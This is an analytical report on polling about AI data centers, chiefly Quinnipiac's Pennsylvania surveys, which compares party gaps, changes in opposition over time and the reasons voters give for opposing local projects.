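In Quinnipiac University's February poll, none of the eighteen published questions before the one on data centers mentioned AI, electricity or water. Three were about the national economy and voters' own finances, and could have made some people think about household costs. Three others mentioned President Trump or his administration, which might matter because linking data centers to Trump lowers support among Democrats. In POLITICO's poll, 49 percent of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 backed building more data centers in the United States, but only 28 percent did when the question mentioned a push by Trump to develop AI. Quinnipiac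 made no such link and asked about three other state issues between those earlier questions and the one on data centers, so any effect was probably small.

Quinnipiac University's *44% of Voters Say They Are Financially Worse Off* (2026) shows that in the July 2026 interview, by contrast, voters had already answered three questions mentioning AI before the one about a data center in their community. One listed AI data centers among eleven issues that might affect their vote for governor. The other two came immediately before the community question. They asked for voters' opinion of AI, which 47 percent viewed unfavorably and 22 percent favorably, and how closely voters followed news about AI data centers. A voter who had just criticized AI might have been more willing to oppose something called an AI data center.

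Opposition was 6 points higher in July than in February, and the new question order could account for some of that increase. Quinnipiac could have tested this by asking half of the sample the questions in the old order.

People do not always try to be consistent, though. *Data Centers Are Spooking Americans* (Clark, Halsey and Alvarez, 2026) describes a March survey in which 2,187 people answered questions about banning data centers and then about a proposed data center in their county. About 10 percent supported both a ban and the data center. Clark and colleagues think these people did not realize a ban would stop the project. Some may have wanted a ban elsewhere but welcomed the jobs at home. Either way, their answers about a general policy were a poor guide to their answers about a local project.

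### Why the result is not a forecast for a township

Every voter in the Quinnipiac poll answered about their own community, so the 68 percent who were opposed had many different places in mind. Opposition to a project in any one township could be higher or lower. The poll averaged about 12 interviews in each of Pennsylvania's 67 counties, far too few for local estimates.

Most voters were probably thinking about a hypothetical building. In Emerson's November survey, only 33 percent of Pennsylvanians thought their area had a recently built or proposed data center, while 23 percent thought it did not and 44 percent were unsure. The share who thought so was 60 percent among those very familiar with data centers and 8 percent among those not at all familiar. Seventy-one percent of respondents had received no information about data centers from local officials. Awareness had probably risen by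 February, as the number of proposals grew.

Opposition to local data centers also varied by region. Emerson found that 54 percent opposed them in northeastern Pennsylvania, where developers were especially active, compared with 45 percent in the southeast, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Pennsylvanians really feel about AI data centers* (2025). Opposition in the northeast was 12 points above the statewide figure, and it probably varied more among townships than among regions.

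The Climate Power survey offers some evidence about opinion in places where people are fighting over a real project. Global Strategy Group interviewed registered voters nationwide from 9 to 19 April 2026, with extra interviews in counties where a developer had canceled a data center project, residents had organized against one, or local government had blocked or restricted data centers. Rural voters in these contested counties were far more opposed than voters overall to having a data center in their community. They also viewed data centers unfavorably by 46 to 34 percent, while voters nationwide viewed them favorably by 39 to 35. But in contested urban and suburban counties, opinion was close to the national average.

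The rural result comes from 272 interviews, enough to show a difference of this size. However, the result does not show that the disputes turned people against data centers. A county could count as contested because its residents had already objected, so the survey would find more opposition there even if the disputes changed nobody's mind.

People who live near a data center seem more supportive of new ones. In POLITICO's January poll, 53 percent of people within a mile of a data center would support building another, compared with 31 percent of those at least 20 miles away. Plautz and Marshall suggest that city dwellers are more used to such buildings. Opposition could therefore be well above Quinnipiac's 68 percent in a rural township facing its first proposal, and well below it in a suburb that already has data centers.

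## How far Republicans, Democrats and independents agree

In Quinnipiac's February 2026 poll, Republicans, Democrats and independents all leaned against a local data center, but in different proportions.

Republicans and Democrats leaned the same way on only two subjects in Quinnipiac University's nineteen questions, data centers and cellphones in schools. The one possible exception is the question about Stacy Garrity, because majorities in both parties had not heard enough about her to have an opinion.

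### The party gap compared with other issues

The table shows the percentage of each group who took the majority position on the four state issues in the February poll.

| | Republicans | Independents | Democrats | Gap between Republicans and Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban cellphones in schools | 78 | 73 | 64 | 14 |
| Oppose an AI data center in the community | 53 | 67 | 81 | 28 |
| Legalize recreational marijuana | 32 | 63 | 72 | 40 |
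| Raise the minimum wage to $15 | 32 | 67 | 95 | 63 |

Republicans and Democrats differed far more on national politics. They were 78 points apart on whether to give most undocumented immigrants a path to legal status and 87 points apart on President Trump's job approval.

Each party group was small, so the order of the four issues is uncertain. Under the same assumptions about subgroups as before, the 28-point gap on data centers has a margin of error of about 10 points, and the difference between two such gaps has a margin of about 15 points. Chance could therefore explain why the gap on data centers was 14 points wider than the gap on cellphones, or 12 points narrower than the gap on marijuana, but it could not explain the 35-point difference from the gap on the minimum wage.

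Some of the 28-point gap between the parties in opposition to a local data center reflects indecision among Republicans. Nineteen percent of Republicans gave no opinion, compared with 7 percent of Democrats. Among those who gave one, 65 percent of Republicans and 87 percent of Democrats were opposed, a gap of 22 points. Among all respondents in each party, the gap in support was 16 points.

Men and women also differed, by 14 points in opposition and 18 in support, compared with 5 to 11 points on the other three state issues. Party differences would explain only about 4 of the 14 points in opposition, because women were 14 points more likely than men to want a Democratic House of Representatives and Democrats were 28 points more opposed than Republicans. POLITICO's January poll found a similar gap nationally, with 58 percent of men and 41 percent of women supporting building more data centers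 in the country, according to Plautz and Marshall.

Independents were halfway between the two parties in February, 14 points from each. They have been closer to Democrats in most later polls that report all three groups.

### Pennsylvania Republicans on other data center questions

Two later polls asked Pennsylvania voters about data centers without placing one in their community, and in neither were most Republicans opposed.

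The Philadelphia Inquirer, The New York Times and Siena University surveyed 760 likely voters from 17 to 21 August 2026. Sixty-two percent opposed building AI data centers in the United States and 33 percent supported it. But Republicans supported it by 51 to 42 percent, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Buried in New PA Poll* (2026), which took the figures from the poll's detailed tables. Marcellus Drilling News is a trade publication for the natural gas industry, which stands to gain from data centers' demand for power, but the Inquirer also reported that just over half of Republicans were in favor.

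Among Republicans, supporters of building lead opponents by 9 points, which is too small a lead to be secure. The Philadelphia Inquirer gives a margin of error of 6.6 points for Republicans in this poll, so the margin on the lead is about 13 points. The true figure could be anything from a 4-point lead for opponents to a 22-point lead for supporters. Even that range is probably too narrow, because the published margins seem to leave out the design effect. If there was no design effect, the margins for the three party groups imply about 740 interviews in total, which is almost the whole sample.

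Opposition also varied widely by age. It was 83 percent among likely voters under 30, 71 percent among those aged 30 to 44, and more than half in each older group.

From 1 to 5 October, Quinnipiac instead asked 1,159 likely voters whether AI data centers in Pennsylvania would do more harm than good, considering the costs and benefits. Voters expected more harm by 64 to 24 percent. Democrats did so by 80 to 11 and independents by 72 to 20, but 40 percent of Republicans expected more harm and 44 percent more good. The Quinnipiac University Poll called the political gaps "wide" and accurately described Republicans as divided, since the 4-point lead for "more good" among them is within its margin of error of about 12 points.

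The party gap was 28 points in February and 40 in October. This increase does not show that the parties moved apart, because Quinnipiac changed both the question and the population it surveyed. Quinnipiac warns against comparing its October results for likely voters with its earlier results for registered voters.

### Why Republicans answered differently

Three explanations are plausible. Republicans may approve of the industry but not want to live near it. They may be following President Trump's policy when a question is about the country. Or the polls may differ because of their wording and samples. All three could be partly true, but they lead to different predictions.

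An April 2026 Change Research survey is consistent with the idea that Republicans object mainly to nearby sites. Between 47 and 52 percent of Republicans, depending on the wording, supported building data centers in the United States, but a small majority opposed building them in their local area. Both results come from the same survey, so a difference between samples cannot explain the gap.

Democrats, like Republicans, are more reluctant about nearby sites. In Change Research's December 2025 survey, support was 9 points lower for building locally than for building in the country in both parties, at 47 percent versus 56 among Republican-aligned voters and 24 percent versus 33 among Democratic-aligned voters. Republicans seem to change sides between the two questions because their support starts near 50 percent, while most Democrats are opposed either way.

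The size of the effect also fits the Pennsylvania results. Republican opposition was 11 points higher when Quinnipiac asked about the community in February than when it asked about the country in August, and Change Research found differences of 10 to 12 points among all voters. Republican support differed more, at 28 percent in February and 51 percent in August, but 19 percent of Republicans gave no opinion in February, compared with about 7 percent in August. The margins of error are wide, so the close match is partly luck.

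The evidence is mixed on whether Trump's supporters are the group most in favor of data centers. They might be expected to be, because his administration has made rapid AI development a priority and cites competition with China as a reason, which should persuade them. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) quotes an October CNBC poll in which supporters of Trump's MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI rather than pause, by 55 to 27 percent. But only 29 percent of them would support a data center within 10 miles of their home, and 40 percent would oppose one. Among all Republicans and Republican-leaning voters, 24 percent would support one, five points fewer than among MAGA supporters.

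The argument about competing with China doesn't win over most Trump voters either. In a June survey of 2,585 people by Noble Predictive Insights, 41 percent of Trump voters said competing with China was most important, while 44 percent said the costs of data centers were not worth the strain. Among Harris voters, 19 percent chose competing with China and 63 percent chose the costs, according to Beecher Local's *Poll* (2026).

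Trump's name seems to put Democrats off more than it attracts Republicans. The clearest sign is that support among Harris voters fell 21 points when POLITICO's pollsters mentioned a Trump push to develop AI, although that question also added a mention of AI, so Trump may not account for the whole drop. By August, Pennsylvania Republicans were also getting conflicting signals from their own party. Garrity, their candidate for governor, had called for a temporary pause on all data center development in the state, while Trump still wanted more of it.

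The polls differ in wording and sampling, so their results differ even when they ask about the same place. From 29 May to 1 June, The Economist and YouGov asked American adults whether new data centers were good or bad for the country. Among Trump voters, "bad" led "good" by 10 points, according to The Common Sense's *Americans Divided On New Data Centers* (2026). This result is hard to reconcile with a Republican lead in favor of national construction. People may not oppose something they think is bad for the country, but they are less likely to support it. Pennsylvania's Republicans may also differ from Trump voters elsewhere.

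By contrast, Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* found a partisan split over a data center in respondents' local community. Republicans supported one by 15 points, while Democrats opposed one by 5. About a third of all respondents were unsure.

Reluctance to live near a data center fits the figures best, because the effect appears within a single survey and is about large enough to account for them. Partisanship helps explain why Republicans are more favorable than Democrats to begin with, but loyalty to Trump does not explain why so many Republicans oppose a local site. Question wording and sampling make it uncertain whether a majority of Pennsylvania Republicans support building data centers anywhere. A pollster would need to ask a larger sample of them about building in the country, the state and their community in the same interview to settle that.

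### How far apart the parties are nationally

The next table compares 2026 polls that asked about a nearby data center. It shows opponents' lead over supporters in percentage points, so a negative number means supporters were ahead.

| | Location | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, February (Pennsylvania only) | In the community | 25 | 69 |
| Public First for POLITICO, July | Within 3 miles of home | −1 (Trump voters) | 31 (Harris voters) |
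| Heatmap Pro, August | In the area | 43 | 75 |
| CNBC, October | Within 10 miles of home | 11 (MAGA supporters) | 76 |

Heatmap's figures, which NationofChange reports, also show opposition leading support by 65 points among independents, closer to the lead among Democrats than among Republicans. In every poll, opposition's lead was at least 32 points larger among Democrats than among Republicans. Republicans were clearly opposed in only some of the polls.

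The POLITICO result is the main exception. Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* (2026) reports that 53 percent of Harris voters and 33 percent of Trump voters opposed a data center within three miles of their home. According to BTW Media, 22 percent of Harris voters and 34 percent of Trump voters supported one. Trump voters thus split about evenly between support, opposition and taking neither side, an option that Quinnipiac did not offer.

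In January, Trump voters supported a nearby data center by 45 to 26 percent and Harris voters by 36 to 33. By July, the gap in opposition between the two groups had grown from 7 points to 20, mainly because Harris voters had turned against data centers faster. Long and Blaeser (2026), in *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds*, described attitudes as "increasingly sour and politically polarized". Trump voters also became more opposed, moving away from the president's position, which is further evidence against loyalty as the main explanation.

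Americans also increasingly associate data centers with Republicans. In October, nearly half named Republicans as the party most eager to build them, up from 38 percent in January, according to Politico's *Poll* (2026). If that association strengthens, the parties could move further apart, as they have on other issues that began without a clear party divide.

Other surveys offer more evidence of agreement across parties. Volcovici and Lange report a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 people in June 2026 in which two-thirds of Democrats and half of Republicans said they would oppose a data center in their community. Only 33 percent of those polled agreed that building data centers rapidly was mainly a good thing, and Republicans were only slightly more likely than Democrats to agree. That month, the National Security Institute found that majorities of Republicans, Democrats and independents opposed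 a local data center. Gallup also found majorities opposed in all three groups, although 56 percent of Democrats were strongly opposed, compared with 39 percent of Republicans.

Charles Franklin, who runs the Marquette Law School poll in Wisconsin, told Pluribus News in *Data centers plunge in popularity as energy costs rise* that data centers were the issue on which Democrats, Republicans and independents were most likely to agree, and that they "don't have a partisan friend". His description fits opinion about local sites in most polls, but it fits Pennsylvania Republicans less well when the question is about the country or the state.

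A September 2026 poll by AP-NORC and the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago (EPIC) covered a related subject, the environmental impact of AI. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports that Americans had become more concerned about that impact over the past year. In the previous AP-NORC and EPIC poll, 72 percent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about it, according to EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*. The parties were closer on AI than on any other industry in that survey, but still 13 points apart. "Unified" is therefore reasonable in the sense that both parties share the worry, but they don't share it equally. Concern about the environment also differs from opposition to a particular data center, since a person can worry about AI's use of water and still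 want the jobs.

In February 2026, more Pennsylvania voters opposed than supported an AI data center in their community, whether they were Republicans, Democrats or independents. The data do not show that Republicans and Democrats in the state agree about AI data centers.

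## Whether opposition grew after February 2026

Opposition was higher when Quinnipiac University asked Pennsylvania voters the same question again in July 2026. Of the 895 registered voters it interviewed from 9 to 13 July, 74 percent would oppose building an AI data center in their community, up from 68 percent in February, and 16 percent would support it, down from 20 percent. Opposition rose from 53 to 64 percent among Republicans, from 67 to 77 percent among independents, and from 81 to 82 percent among Democrats.

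The Philadelphia Inquirer mistakenly dated the interviews to 9–13 June. The two polls were about 20 weeks apart, not the 16 those dates imply, which matters when working out how fast opinion changed.

The 6-point increase in opposition is close to what chance alone can produce with samples of this size. Quinnipiac put the increase in its headline, and its analyst Tim Malloy said opposition was growing "as the inevitable new industry plants roots in their neighborhoods." WPSU's *New poll finds opposition to data centers is growing among Pa. voters* described the increase the same way.

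### Whether chance could explain the increase

A common way to check is to see whether the two polls' ranges overlap. February's 68 percent had a range of about 64 to 72, and July's 74 percent had a range of about 70 to 78, so they do. That does not settle the matter, because a real change can still leave the ranges overlapping. For chance to explain the whole gap, one poll would have to be too low and the other too high at the same time. The proper test uses the standard error of the change:

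standard error of the change = √(p₁ × (1 − p₁) ÷ n₁ + p₂ × (1 − p₂) ÷ n₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two percentages written as fractions, and n₁ and n₂ are the effective sample sizes. February's was about 435. July's published margin of 4.3 points, which also includes the design effect, implies about 520. The calculation for opposition is then:

February: 0.68 × 0.32 ÷ 435 = 0.00050

July: 0.74 × 0.26 ÷ 520 = 0.00037

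standard error = √(0.00050 + 0.00037) = 0.0295, or about 3 points

The 6-point increase only just passes the usual 95 percent test, which requires a change of at least 1.96 standard errors, or 5.8 points here. If opinion had not changed, two polls like these would differ by 6 points or more about 4 times in 100. The 95 percent confidence interval for the true increase runs from almost zero to about 12 points.

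Rounding could account for even that narrow pass. Quinnipiac publishes whole percentages, so the increase before rounding could have been anywhere from 5 to 7 points, and an increase below 5.8 points would fail.

The 4-point fall in support is not statistically significant. Its standard error is 2.5 points, so the fall is 1.6 standard errors, and a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 11% of the time if support had not changed. Opponents' lead over supporters grew by 10 points, from 48 to 58, with a margin of error of about 10 points.

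Ignoring the design effect would make the increase look much more certain than it is. Using the full 836 and 895 interviews as the sample sizes would lower the standard error of the change in opposition to 2.2 points, and the increase would easily pass a significance test.

### Changes by party and sex

The table gives the percentage opposed in each poll, with the percentage in support in parentheses. The margins of error are estimates based on the same assumptions about subgroups as before.

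| | February | July | Change in opposition, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All registered voters | 68 (20) | 74 (16) | +6 ± 5.8 |
| Republicans | 53 (28) | 64 (25) | +11 ± 10.8 |
| Independents | 67 (22) | 77 (11) | +10 ± 11.3 |
| Democrats | 81 (12) | 82 (11) | +1 ± 8.5 |
| Men | 61 (29) | 68 (22) | +7 ± 8.6 |
| Women | 75 (11) | 80 (10) | +5 ± 7.5 |

Republicans and independents account for nearly all of the statewide increase in opposition, but neither group's increase is clearly statistically significant on its own. The Republican increase is right at the threshold, and the independent one falls short. Support among independents fell by half, which is significant, but with a dozen comparisons in the table, it would not be surprising if one passed by chance.

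Much of the change among Republicans came from people making up their minds. The share of Republicans with no opinion fell from 19 to 10 percent, while support fell only 3 points. Among Republicans who gave an opinion, opposition rose from 65 to 72 percent.

By July, most of the state's Republican voters opposed a data center in their community, which had been unclear from the February poll. The range for Republican opposition in July was about 57 to 71 percent. The gap between Republicans and Democrats narrowed from 28 points to 18, but this change is within its margin of error of about 14 points.

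### Differences between the two polls

The test assumes that the two polls differed only in whom they happened to reach, but the order of the questions changed too. If the three AI questions asked earlier in the July poll added even half a point to opposition, the remaining increase would fail the test.

Quinnipiac may also have changed its weighting between the two polls, which could have created a false increase in opposition by making the July sample more Democratic.

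There is little sign that the increase in opposition came from a more Democratic sample in July. In both polls, voters preferred a Democratic House of Representatives by 49 to 43 percent, and 56 percent approved of Shapiro's work as governor. President Trump's approval was 40 percent in February and 39 percent in July. Republicans seem to have made up slightly more of the July sample, so adjusting for party would make the increase closer to 7 points than 6.

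Question order is therefore the more serious doubt. Quinnipiac's two polls cannot resolve it, so the case for a real increase depends partly on what other pollsters found.

### What the Annenberg surveys add

The best evidence of a real increase after February 2026 comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, although its surveys are national rather than specific to Pennsylvania. In February and March 2026, and again from 16 June to 19 July, it asked American adults the same question about new data centers in their area. Opposition rose from 49 to 61 percent, and support fell from 21 to 14 percent.

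The second survey had 1,320 respondents and a margin of error of 3.5 points. If the first survey's margin was similar, the margin of error for the change is about 5 points, so chance cannot explain a 12-point increase.

Annenberg's other questions help rule out the possibility that the summer survey simply reached more people who dislike AI. If it had, answers about AI in general should also have become more negative, but they did not. The share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years was 42 percent in the spring and 39 percent in the summer. The share saying the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at about 68 percent. Annenberg's two surveys were not identical either, because the summer questionnaire added questions about AI's effect on six areas of life.

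Opposition rose twice as much in Annenberg's polling as in Quinnipiac's, but the two increases are compatible given their margins of error. Annenberg offered a neutral answer, and the share choosing it fell by about 5 points, so some people may have moved from neutral to opposed. Quinnipiac offered no neutral answer, so people like them might already have said "oppose" in February.

Opposition rose significantly among both Democrats and Republicans in the Annenberg surveys, according to WHYY's *Opposition to data center construction is rising sharply, survey says*. Opposition had less room to grow among Pennsylvania's Democrats, since 81 percent were already opposed in February. Even after the increase, only 69 percent of Democrats nationally were opposed.

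Other national pollsters who repeated their own questions also found that opposition grew. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reports that opposition to local construction "jumped" between December 2025 and September 2026 in Navigator Research's surveys. Views of AI itself also became much less favorable in those surveys, unlike in Annenberg's, so the increase may not reflect a change in opinions of data centers alone.

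At the rates of increase recorded by Heatmap Pro, Emerson and Change Research, opposition would grow by roughly 7, 14 and 15 points, respectively, over 20 weeks. Those surveys covered different periods, and opinion may not change at a steady pace. Still, Quinnipiac's 6-point increase is smaller than all three, so question order isn't needed to explain it. Opposition in Pennsylvania very probably grew between February and July, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

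### Opposition among people who follow the news

In July, Quinnipiac also asked voters how closely they were following news about AI data centers. The next table gives their answers in percent.

| Following the news | Share of voters | Oppose | Support | Don't know or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very closely | 26 | 86 | 12 | 2 |
| Somewhat closely | 50 | 75 | 18 | 7 |
| Not too closely | 24 | 60 | 15 | 25 |

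Opposition was 26 points higher among the voters who followed the news most closely than among those who followed it least. The margin of error on that gap is about 10 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't establish that people like data centers less as they learn more about them.

The rest of the table suggests a simpler reading, that following the news is linked much more strongly to having an opinion than to which opinion a voter holds. Support was about the same among the closest followers and the least attentive voters, but 2 percent of the closest followers had no opinion, compared with 25 percent of the least attentive. Among voters who gave an opinion, 88 percent of the closest followers and 80 percent of the least attentive were opposed, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

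Even the 26-point gap would not show that information causes opposition. People who already dislike a proposed data center may read more about it for that reason, and living near a proposed site could lead people both to read about it and to oppose it. Quinnipiac asked each person only once, so its figures are consistent with all three explanations.

People can also pay attention to the subject without knowing much about it. In a June 2026 national poll reported in CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area*, few people said they knew a lot about data centers.

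The effect of information also depends on what people learn. Reading about a Microsoft data center's water and electricity use seemed to raise opposition in the December 2025 YouGov survey. Rainey Center's *Data Centers* (2026) reports that telling voters that modern data centers recycle their water raised net support (support minus opposition) by 31 points. That change could occur if about 16 in 100 voters switched from opposition to support. The Rainey Center measured responses to a single favorable claim, a much easier test than a public debate in which opponents can reply.

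A pollster could test whether news coverage changes minds by interviewing the same people twice and checking whether those who were following the news at the first interview had become more opposed by the second. An experiment that showed randomly chosen people different news stories would be a better test. Annenberg found that people's earlier use of AI did not predict their later opposition to data centers, but using AI is not the same as following news about data centers.

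WPSU also said the July results showed Pennsylvanians becoming more aware of data centers. That may be true, but Quinnipiac did not ask in February how much attention people were paying to the issue, so its polls cannot show an increase.

### Pennsylvania polls after July

A month later, a poll by a different organization found even higher opposition. Yost (2026), in *Franklin & Marshall College Poll Release*, reports that 79 percent of Pennsylvania's registered voters opposed having a data center built in their community. The college interviewed 501 voters from 17 to 23 August, with a margin of error of 5.5 points including the design effect. At 79 percent, the margin is about 4.5 points, giving a range of roughly 75 to 83 percent.

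Franklin & Marshall's result is good evidence for the level of opposition Quinnipiac found in July, because the two polls used quite different methods. Franklin & Marshall drew its sample from a voter list, let people answer by phone or online, and weighted the results by factors including party registration and voting history. Its sample contained more Democrats and fewer independents than Quinnipiac's, but this does not explain the higher figure, because applying Quinnipiac's July opposition rates for each party to Franklin & Marshall's party mix still gives about 74 percent.

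The August poll is weaker evidence of further growth. The 5-point difference from July is within its margin of error of about 6 points, and any of the differences in method could have contributed to it. That same week, Shapiro announced what he called the "strictest guardrails in the nation" for data centers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The announcement could have moved answers in either direction.

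Marcellus Drilling News reported a figure of 62 percent from the Siena poll of the same week, but that question was about the whole country, so the figure does not mean that opposition had fallen since July.

In December 2025 Axios said Pennsylvanians weren't "outright against" data centers, citing Emerson's survey. That survey's 42 percent can't be used as the start of a trend either, because Emerson offered a neutral answer. Only the increase from 68 to 74 percent comes from the same pollster asking the same question both times.

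Some later polls measured opinion about policy instead. *Most Pennsylvanians Want Data Center Development Paused, Strongly Regulated, or Discouraged Altogether* (Young 2026), an article for the Ohio River Valley Institute, combines in its title people who want to halt construction and people who would allow it under strict rules, so that majority cannot be compared with the 74 percent. Quinnipiac's October poll asked about harm and benefit to the state, so it did not add a comparable result.

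On 24 November, a pollster previewed a forthcoming Pennsylvania survey for the news service The Center Square. The data showed that Pennsylvanians wanted state lawmakers to act on data centers, according to the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *Pennsylvanians want action in Harrisburg on data centers, pollster says* (2026). That is different from opposing a data center nearby, since some people who want new rules would accept a project that met them. Franklin & Marshall's 79 percent therefore appears to be the latest Pennsylvania figure for local opposition.

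Nationally, Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* gave a lower figure on 23 November. Rasmussen's question and methods differ from those of the earlier surveys, so the lower figure does not show that opposition had started to fall. A better test would be a new Quinnipiac poll of Pennsylvania's registered voters with the community question placed, as in February, before any other mention of AI.

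## Why people oppose a data center nearby

Quinnipiac's February 2026 poll did not ask Pennsylvania voters why they opposed or supported a data center, so evidence of their reasons has to come from other surveys, most of them national. Electricity, water and the quality of local life come up repeatedly in those surveys, but their ranking as concerns depends heavily on how the pollster asked.

### Reasons from a list and reasons in people's own words

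A month later, Quinnipiac asked adults nationwide nearly the same question. Of the 1,397 interviewed from 19 to 23 March, 65 percent opposed an AI data center in their community and 24 percent supported one, close to the Pennsylvania result. Interviewers then asked opponents which of three possible reasons, if any, applied to them. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 72 percent chose electricity costs, 64 percent water use and 41 percent noise.

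Those are percentages of opponents. About 47 percent of all adults both opposed a data center and gave electricity costs as a reason. Electricity's 8-point lead over water is too large to be due to chance.

Gallup got more varied answers in April, when it asked members of its web panel to explain their position in their own words. Half of the opponents mentioned the use of resources, but only 18 percent mentioned energy and 18 percent water. The Washington Times (2026) reports that 22 percent of opponents in the poll mentioned quality of life, 20 percent living costs, 16 percent pollution and 14 percent a negative view of AI.

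America Is All In (2026), a coalition that campaigns for climate action, reports a survey with a third format, between the other two, in which people picked their top three concerns from a list. The table compares results from the three formats, in percent. The middle column covers everyone surveyed, while the other two cover only opponents.

| | Chosen from a list of three | Ranked in the top three concerns | Given in people's own words |
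|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 72 (costs) | 38 (utility costs) | 18 (energy use) |
| Water | 64 | 27 | 18 |
| Noise | 41 | – | Part of the 16 for pollution |

Offering people a list of reasons inflates the number who cite each one, because the list reminds them of reasons they might not have thought of and agreeing takes no effort. Opponents who chose any of Quinnipiac's reasons chose two on average. The National Security Institute at the University of Virginia saw a similar effect in June, when it asked about 3,200 adults how far each of five factors had influenced their judgment. Nearly 80 percent said that all five had. A list also hides the reasons it omits, and Quinnipiac's left out pollution, the loss of farmland and dislike of AI.

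Open questions tend to undercount concerns, because people usually give only the first reason or two that come to mind. Pollsters also have to sort the answers into categories. Gallup counted energy use under resources and higher utility bills under economic effects, so its 18 percent leaves out some people who were worried about their bills. Even if nobody had mentioned both energy and living costs, the two would total 38 percent, about half of Quinnipiac's figure for electricity costs.

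The 72 percent is therefore best reported as the share of opponents nationwide who agreed that electricity costs were part of their reason for opposing data centers. Those costs may not have been their main reason.

Republicans and Democrats gave similar reasons. When the National Security Institute asked people to explain their views, "water" and "power" were the most common words among opponents in both parties, although Democrats used "environment" much more often than Republicans did.

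### Which expectations go with opposition

People do not always know what shaped their opinion. Stephen Ansolabehere, a political scientist at Harvard, took a less direct approach. In a November 2025 YouGov survey, he asked 1,000 Americans whether they would support building a large facility nearby and how they thought it would affect local quality of life, pollution, economic growth, electricity prices and long-term jobs. He then worked out which expectations were most closely linked to support.

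Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) reports that 66 percent of respondents expected a data center to raise electricity prices and 58 percent expected more pollution, but nearly two-thirds expected long-term jobs. People who thought a data center would lower electricity prices were 36 percentage points more likely to support it than people who thought it would raise them.

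That comparison is misleading on its own, because people who expect higher prices often expect other harms too. Ansolabehere used regression to compare, in effect, people who have the same expectations about pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life but differ on electricity prices. The link between expected prices and support was then about half as strong. Expected quality of life mattered nearly three times as much as any other factor, and the others, including prices, mattered about equally.

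This kind of regression shows association but doesn't establish what causes opposition. People who already dislike data centers may predict a worse quality of life because of that dislike. Quality of life also overlaps with the other factors. If higher bills make life in a town worse, holding quality of life constant removes part of the effect of bills, so the regression understates how much bills matter.

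Gallup's March survey also suggests that bills are only part of the explanation. Among people who worried about the quality of the environment, 78 percent opposed a local data center, compared with 52 percent of those who did not. The gap in opposition was only 8 points between people who worried about the cost and availability of energy and those who did not. These comparisons are not adjusted for party or any other factor.

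Higher bills alone also don't easily explain how much money people want in exchange for their support. Non-supporters told the National Security Institute they would want a median of $10,000, which would cover a bill increase of $25 a month for 33 years. People with household incomes above $150,000 wanted a median of $50,000. The offer was hypothetical, so some respondents may have named a high figure as a way of refusing.

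Ansolabehere's survey predates most of the rise in opposition. His respondents averaged 0.51 on a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support). Pew Research Center has since measured how expectations changed by surveying 8,512 American adults in January 2026 and 10,548 in July and August. The table uses figures from *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) and shows the percentage who called data centers "mostly bad" for each item.

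| | January | August | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The environment | 39 | 54 | +15 |
| Home energy costs | 38 | 50 | +12 |
| Quality of life nearby | 30 | 49 | +19 |
| Local jobs | 15 | 24 | +9 |
| Local tax revenue | 12 | 21 | +9 |

Views of quality of life worsened most, which fits Ansolabehere's finding but does not confirm it, because views on all five subjects worsened together, as they would if people had come to dislike data centers more in general.

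### Whether people are really judging the AI industry

Ansolabehere thinks people judge data centers as they judge "other big industrial projects nearby," by weighing benefits against burdens. His respondents rated data centers (0.51) more favorably than petrochemical plants (0.37) but less favorably than car factories (0.57) and e-commerce warehouses (0.61).

An experiment led the National Security Institute to a different conclusion. It randomly assigned 809 adults to consider a data center, a distribution warehouse, a nuclear power plant or a landfill within 10 miles of their home. Each person judged only one facility, without comparing it with the others. *The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers* (Cole, 2026) reports that people liked warehouses most and landfills least, and that data centers were less welcome than nuclear plants.

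With about 200 people per facility, a gap of less than 10 points between two facilities could be due to chance. However, Gallup found a much larger gap between data centers and nuclear plants in its March telephone survey of 1,000 adults. Seventy-one percent opposed a data center in their area, and 53 percent opposed a nuclear plant. Men account for most of the difference. According to Gallup (2026), 68 percent of men opposed a data center and only 38 percent opposed a nuclear plant, compared with 76 and 67 percent of women.

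The National Security Institute also asked who would benefit from each facility. People expected data centers to help their town less than any of the other three facilities, but to help the country almost as much as nuclear plants. Data centers were the only facility whose expected benefits grew with distance from home. This makes it harder for the industry to win over a town by appealing to the national interest. Daniel Castro, president of the technology policy think tank ITIF, compares data centers to highways and warns that blocking them would deprive the country of investment and opportunities. Many opponents may agree with him and still expect no benefit for their own town.

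People in the experiment also rated data center developers as the most opportunistic of the four kinds of builder, meaning the most willing to break promises or hurt the community to get ahead. A third of those who considered a warehouse brought up jobs unprompted, always favorably. Fifteen percent of those who considered a data center brought up jobs, and one in five of that group (only about six people) was skeptical.

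Based on these results, the institute says that people were judging the AI industry as a whole. "We think people are channeling that resistance into data centers," said Maura Austin, one of its researchers, in *UVA study says fears about data centers aren't really about data centers* (Kutner, 2026). Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from a May survey of 6,872 registered voters, calling the buildings "a physical symbol of wider AI anxiety."

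The experiment shows that people react differently to different facilities. It is much weaker evidence of why, because a data center differs from a warehouse in power use, water use, noise and jobs as well as its connection with AI. To isolate the effect of AI, researchers would have to describe the same building to everyone and vary only what its computers do. Change Research's split-sample test came close to this, and mentioning AI made little difference.

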